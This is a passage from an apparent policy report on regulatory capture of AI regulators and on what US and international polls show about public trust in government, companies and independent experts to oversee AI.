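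When an agency publishes its reasons, favouritism is easier to spot, because readers can ask why it suspended one company's model and cleared another's on similar evidence. Wei and colleagues also recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for the people who study AI, and better access to policymaking for groups outside the industry. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, including calls for binding rules on contacts between officials and companies. An AI regulator needs those contacts more than a tobacco regulator does, because the companies hold so much of the evidence, so a public record of meetings would do less harm than a ban.

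Judicial review protects companies from an abusive president more reliably than it protects the public from a captured regulator. A developer that loses money when an agency suspends its model has a strong reason to sue and the lawyers to do it. If the agency fails to act, the people at risk may not know it, and American judges are usually reluctant to order an agency to prosecute someone.

State officials can fill part of that gap. The president cannot dismiss California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI without federal permission. If one federal and three state regulators each had an independent 50% chance of being captured, the chance that all four were captured would be about 6%. The real figure would be higher because the same companies lobby all of them, but a company would still have to win over four sets of officials rather than one. Some state officials will sue an unpopular company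 to win votes. Overriding state law would prevent those suits, but it would also remove the protection against capture that state regulators provide.

All these safeguards make officials less responsive to voters as well as to improper pressure. Under the FTC's old rules, about five seats came open every seven years, so a new president who waited for terms to expire would have needed about four years to appoint three of the five commissioners. Voters who had chosen that president for promising stricter or looser AI rules might have seen no change before the next election. This is the best part of Roberts's argument, and it applies whichever party holds the White House.

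How independent regulators should be from politicians may depend on the decision. Voters should control how much risk the country accepts and how much delay it tolerates, because those are choices about values. They have no reason to want their representatives to decide whether a particular model failed a test. Elected politicians could therefore set and change the standard in public, while protected examiners reported whether each model met it. The president could still decide not to enforce the standard, but the examiners' report would already be public.

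### Is capture a reason not to regulate?

Many of Stigler's followers concluded that if industries usually capture their regulators, a country is better off with fewer regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that a central agency would face pressure from others besides AI companies. AI threatens the business of schools, lawyers, doctors and media companies, and they could use safety rules to keep out a useful competitor. A regulator could then be too strict for the public's good even if AI companies hadn't captured it.

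Supporters of regulation can reply that a company with no regulator already makes every decision with its own interest in mind. Suppose the public interest calls for six months of testing before a release, and a company left to itself would do six weeks. If a partly captured agency requires three months, the company has gained at least half of what it wanted from its lobbying, but the public is still safer than it would be with no agency. Opponents who want no regulator must show that capture would leave people worse off than the companies' own choices would.

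A captured agency can leave the public worse off than before. It might keep out a more careful newcomer, or its approval might lead hospitals and banks to trust a dangerous model that they would otherwise have tested themselves. People might also lose existing protections if Congress overrode state laws or shielded approved companies from lawsuits in return for federal supervision. Legislators can't prevent every kind of capture, but they can refuse to trade away these protections. If victims can still sue and states can still enforce their own rules, a weak federal agency is much less likely to make things worse.

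## Whom the public trusts to regulate AI

Legislators who want a strong AI regulator will need support from voters who mostly want more regulation but also mostly doubt that government can do it well. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, and only 8% think it has done too much. The centre surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Pew Research Center surveyed a national panel of adults in the first week of that period. Its report, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". Slightly fewer, 59%, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

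If the same people had given both sets of answers, at least 32% would hold both views, because 65% and 67% add up to 132%. The views are compatible, since someone who thinks Washington has neglected AI for years has good reason to doubt that it will regulate AI well. Pew's 67% therefore probably includes many people who want strict rules, along with others who want government to stay out.

Pew's two questions are also about different tasks, because a company can develop AI responsibly by controlling its own conduct, while a government has to control other people's. The eight-point gap is not evidence that Americans would rather leave safety to the companies.

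### Rating each body or choosing between them

Three other pollsters asked about government and companies in different ways. In late August and early September 2025, Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, asked 2,036 Americans how much they trusted various bodies "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails" (*Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action*, 2025). On 18 and 19 June 2026, Verasight asked 1,690 adults who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). In early October, Navigator Research let people pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

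| Pollster | What people had to do | Government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Rate each separately | 67% had little or no confidence | 59% had little or no confidence |
| Fathom | Rate each separately | 42% trusted federal agencies | 50% trusted them |
| Verasight | Choose who has the final say | 49% | 16% |
| Navigator Research | Pick three from a list | 33% picked a new federal agency | 21% |

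Government did worse than companies when people rated each separately, but better when people had to choose between them. Part of the reason may be that some people have little confidence in either but trust the government slightly more. They would tell Pew that they have little confidence in both, and tell Verasight that the government should decide.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Fathom's respondents rated government and companies on the same task and put companies ahead. Opinion may have turned against the industry since then. By September 2026, only 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults. But Verasight did its survey before the attack on Hugging Face, so that incident cannot explain the government's lead in that survey.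 People may think companies are better at building safeguards and still want officials to be able to overrule them.

The choice matters more to a legislator deciding whether to regulate at all, since somebody must have the final say. Once an agency exists, the ratings become more important because they suggest how many people would rely on its approval of a model.

### The appeal of independent experts

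Independent experts from outside government and companies were the most common choice in Navigator's survey, at 48%, while 21% of respondents chose an international organisation and 17% trusted nobody on the list. Fathom's respondents also put independent experts first, at 56%, including 59% of Democrats, 56% of Republicans and 48% of independents.

Navigator's respondents could pick both the experts and the agency, so the result doesn't show that they preferred one to the other. The published percentages would fit if everyone who chose the agency had also chosen the experts, or if none of them had. The two bodies would also do different jobs, and most of Verasight's respondents wanted both done. Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment had 89% support, and 80% of respondents would let the federal government block a system it found to pose a risk.

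The word "independent" makes an option more attractive, since few people would say they prefer biased experts. Fathom made its own option more attractive still by mentioning experts "from groups representing the public interest". In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. This question is tougher than most because it mentions the delay, but it doesn't specify who would write the standards. Pollsters should ask whether people would still trust the experts if AI companies chose and paid them, as they would under most current proposals.

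The word "bipartisan" may have a similar effect. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported on 2 October that 74% of voters in the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. That is more than twice the share that picked a new federal agency in Navigator's survey a few days later. Most of the gap probably comes from the format of the questions, because a person can approve of an agency without ranking it among the three bodies they trust most. Voters who liked the idea of a bipartisan agency may be disappointed, since Congress can no longer stop a president from removing the other party's members.

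Some of these pollsters have a stake in the answers. Fathom promotes independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would benefit most from public faith in outside experts. Fathom claims in its summary that Americans trust independent experts "far more than government or industry", but the experts' lead over technology companies was only six points. It also reports trust in the federal government as 35%, but that figure comes from a question about elected officials in Washington, and trust in federal agencies was 42%. Navigator advises progressive campaigners, who generally favour regulation. Verasight paid for its own survey and sells polling, so it gains more from attention than from any particular answer. The preference for outside experts is still fairly solid, because both Fathom and Navigator found it despite having different interests.

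### The institution or the president

Between 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and February 2026, when Donald Trump was, the parties changed places in Pew's surveys.

| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and those who lean towards them | 54% | 74% |
| Republicans and those who lean towards them | 70% | 61% |
| All adults | 62% | 67% |

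Democrats' doubt rose by 20 points and Republicans' fell by 9. If a president from the other party raises doubt by the same number of points in both parties, and there was also a shift common to everyone, then the president's party accounts for 14.5 points and the common shift is a rise of 5.5, close to the five-point rise among all adults. The president's party therefore matters a great deal, but more than half of each party doubted the government even under a president of its own.

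This calculation is rough, because two surveys aren't enough to separate the effect of a change of president from that of everything else that happened in those years. Confidence in companies also moved along party lines, though less. The share with little or no confidence rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. Trump doesn't run those companies, so some of the shift may reflect how people felt about the country, or about technology executives who had grown close to him.

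The reversal came about two months into Trump's term. Pew surveyed about 3,600 people between 24 and 30 March 2025, according to Mahoning Matters, and The Next Web (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. Trump had already revoked Biden's main order on AI, but few respondents are likely to have known this. Most were probably judging the president, or the government as a whole, rather than its record on AI.

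Dislike of Trump does not explain all the doubt either. In an AP-NORC poll taken as the midterms approached, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. But about four in ten trusted neither party on the issue. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it, and roughly three in ten of each chose neither. Fathom found that 33% of independents trusted federal agencies, compared with 40% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans. Confidence in a regulator could be even lower without party loyalty.

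Americans divide along party lines over AI, but less than over most subjects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have handled eight areas of policy better than he had. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest in the survey, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

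People can reasonably judge an agency by the president, who can dismiss its leaders and so influence what they do. But if confidence depends on who is president, it can collapse after an election even though the same examiners are doing the same work. An AI company that lost a dispute with the agency could then expect about half the country to take its side.

### Comparing countries

Between 21 March and 4 April 2025, the pollster Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the results. Trust was lowest in the United States (31%), just below Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%). It was 39% in Great Britain, 49% in Germany and 54% on average. Trust was highest in Singapore (81%), followed by Indonesia (76%).

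Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in March 2025, within the same two weeks, and found that 44% trusted the United States "a lot or some" to regulate AI effectively (*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Two good pollsters can therefore get results 13 points apart for the same country at the same time because their wording, answer scales and samples differ. Such differences in method could explain the gap between the United States and Canada (40%), but not the 50-point gap between the United States and Singapore.

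Ipsos asked only what people believed, which may not reflect the quality of their regulators, so Singapore's score doesn't show that it has a better one. Poland scored 61% and Hungary 33%, though both are in the European Union, where the same law and AI Office cover the most powerful models. Better supervision of those models can't explain the 28-point difference. Poles and Hungarians were more likely thinking of their national governments.

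Americans' low score may also be part of a wider distrust of government. The United States would rank 31st of 39 countries on trust in the national government, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*. People who are hopeful about a technology may also worry less about who controls it. Southeast Asians were among the most optimistic about AI in the Ipsos survey as well as the most trusting. In some countries, people may also be wary of criticising the government to a stranger.

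The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI at work. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% of employees regularly used AI and similar shares trusted it. Trust was mostly between 40% and 48% in North America and Europe. These figures measure trust in the technology, not in regulators. Stanford HAI warns that the online samples in emerging economies were younger, more urban and better educated than the population, although the differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education. KPMG has an interest in the subject because it sells advice on AI.

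People can even trust a regulator that has barely started work. In a separate Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Among Americans, 43% trusted the EU, almost as many as trusted their own country. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, so respondents could not have been judging how it enforced them. They may have admired the EU's law or its reputation for strictness.

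In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, surveyed adults in 33 of its member countries. On average, 42% thought it likely that their government would regulate new technologies such as AI "appropriately to help businesses and citizens use them responsibly", according to the OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026). More people (51%) expected government to be ready to protect lives in a large emergency, and fewer (34%) thought it balanced the interests of present and future generations well. This suggests that people judge government differently on different tasks. But the question about new technologies concerned responsible use by businesses and citizens, which is a very different task from stopping a dangerous AI model.

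### What experiments have tested

An ordinary poll can show that people like independent experts, but to learn whether making an agency more independent would lead people to trust it, researchers need to randomly vary the agency's description and compare the answers. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) came closest to this in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, for which they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025.

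Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment, in which each person saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose the better one. They varied three features at random: whether the proposal put safety or innovation first, whether government or technology firms would be in charge, and whether regulation would be national or international. This randomization let them measure how much each feature changed people's choices.

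People chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56% of the time and the others 44%, a 12-point advantage. Having government rather than firms run the rules gave a proposal an advantage of only about three points, so the purpose of the rules mattered about four times as much as who would run them.

The small overall preference for government regulation over self-regulation by firms came from China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Across the seven countries, people preferred government control of AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace. The 2,029 British respondents were among the keenest on safety and also preferred government to firms. Together with the Ipsos figure of 39%, this suggests that Britain combines demand for regulation with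 doubt about regulators in much the same way as the United States.

Even this experiment's results depend on its wording. In a 2026 survey by Ipsos and Google that Stanford HAI also cites, 58% thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, while 41% preferred to protect industries through regulation. "Protecting industries" sounds like shielding firms from competition, so the result doesn't contradict the preference for safety. Google also has an interest in finding that people favor innovation.

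Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Those with more trust in government were no more likely to agree, after the researchers controlled for age, education, views of AI and other differences. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree. This suggests that advocates of regulation can win support for rules without first restoring faith in government. But people who agree that AI needs regulation may not support a particular agency, and trust might matter more when voters have to decide whether to give one money and power.

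The experiment compared government with firms, but it did not test what would make a government regulator more trusted. Hardly any published experiments vary an AI regulator's independence, expertise, enforcement powers or openness to the public, so there are no reliable effect sizes for those features. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) noted that its survey asked only whether people trusted various bodies to act in the public's interest, and suggested that later surveys also measure competence, transparency and honesty. Pew's question still combines all of these in one word, "confidence". Someone who thinks officials are honest but ignorant would therefore give the same answer as someone who thinks they are clever but corrupt, though different reforms would be needed to win each person's confidence.

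In the OECD's survey, people who thought their government based its decisions on the best available evidence were 6 percentage points more likely to trust the national government than otherwise similar people who did not. This is weaker evidence, because trust may also lead people to judge officials' use of evidence more generously, so a government that used evidence better might not gain those 6 points. The question was also about government in general, not an AI agency.

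A better experiment would test the fifth premise directly. Researchers could describe an agency whose examiners searched a model for 20 planted flaws, and randomly assign people to be told that the examiners found either 18 or 6. If the public can recognise competence, the first group should trust the agency much more. They could also vary the party of the president who appointed the agency's head, to see whether people still noticed the test results when they disliked the president. A large effect would be easy to detect, but a simple comparison would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting one as small as government's three-point lead over firms.

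### How much people know and care

When Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Without the first option, the poll would probably have shown a majority for the government, made up partly of people who were guessing. In a 2025 survey of all 50 US states by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and about a third were not sure.

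Across the OECD, half of adults have only a general idea of what AI is, according to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). The OECD therefore advises against treating answers about government's own use of AI as fully informed, stable attitudes. This caution applies at least as strongly to views of regulators, since few people know any AI regulator's record. When Pew asks whether government can regulate AI effectively, nearly all respondents have to answer based on their opinion of government, AI or the current president.

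These surveys are much better evidence of what people want than of whom they should trust. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents told Annenberg and Navigator that they wanted more regulation, and other pollsters found large majorities in favor of outside safety checks. Uninformed people can have real preferences about how much risk to accept and who should have the final say, but their answers cannot show whether a particular agency deserves their trust.

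Public support for an AI regulator may also be weaker than it looks when the agency most needs it. In Navigator's October survey, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but only 21% put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. For now, most people who support the regulator would probably choose a candidate for other reasons. But the share who put AI in their top five was up from 7% in December 2025, and if it keeps rising, a legislator who weakens the regulator could lose votes over it.
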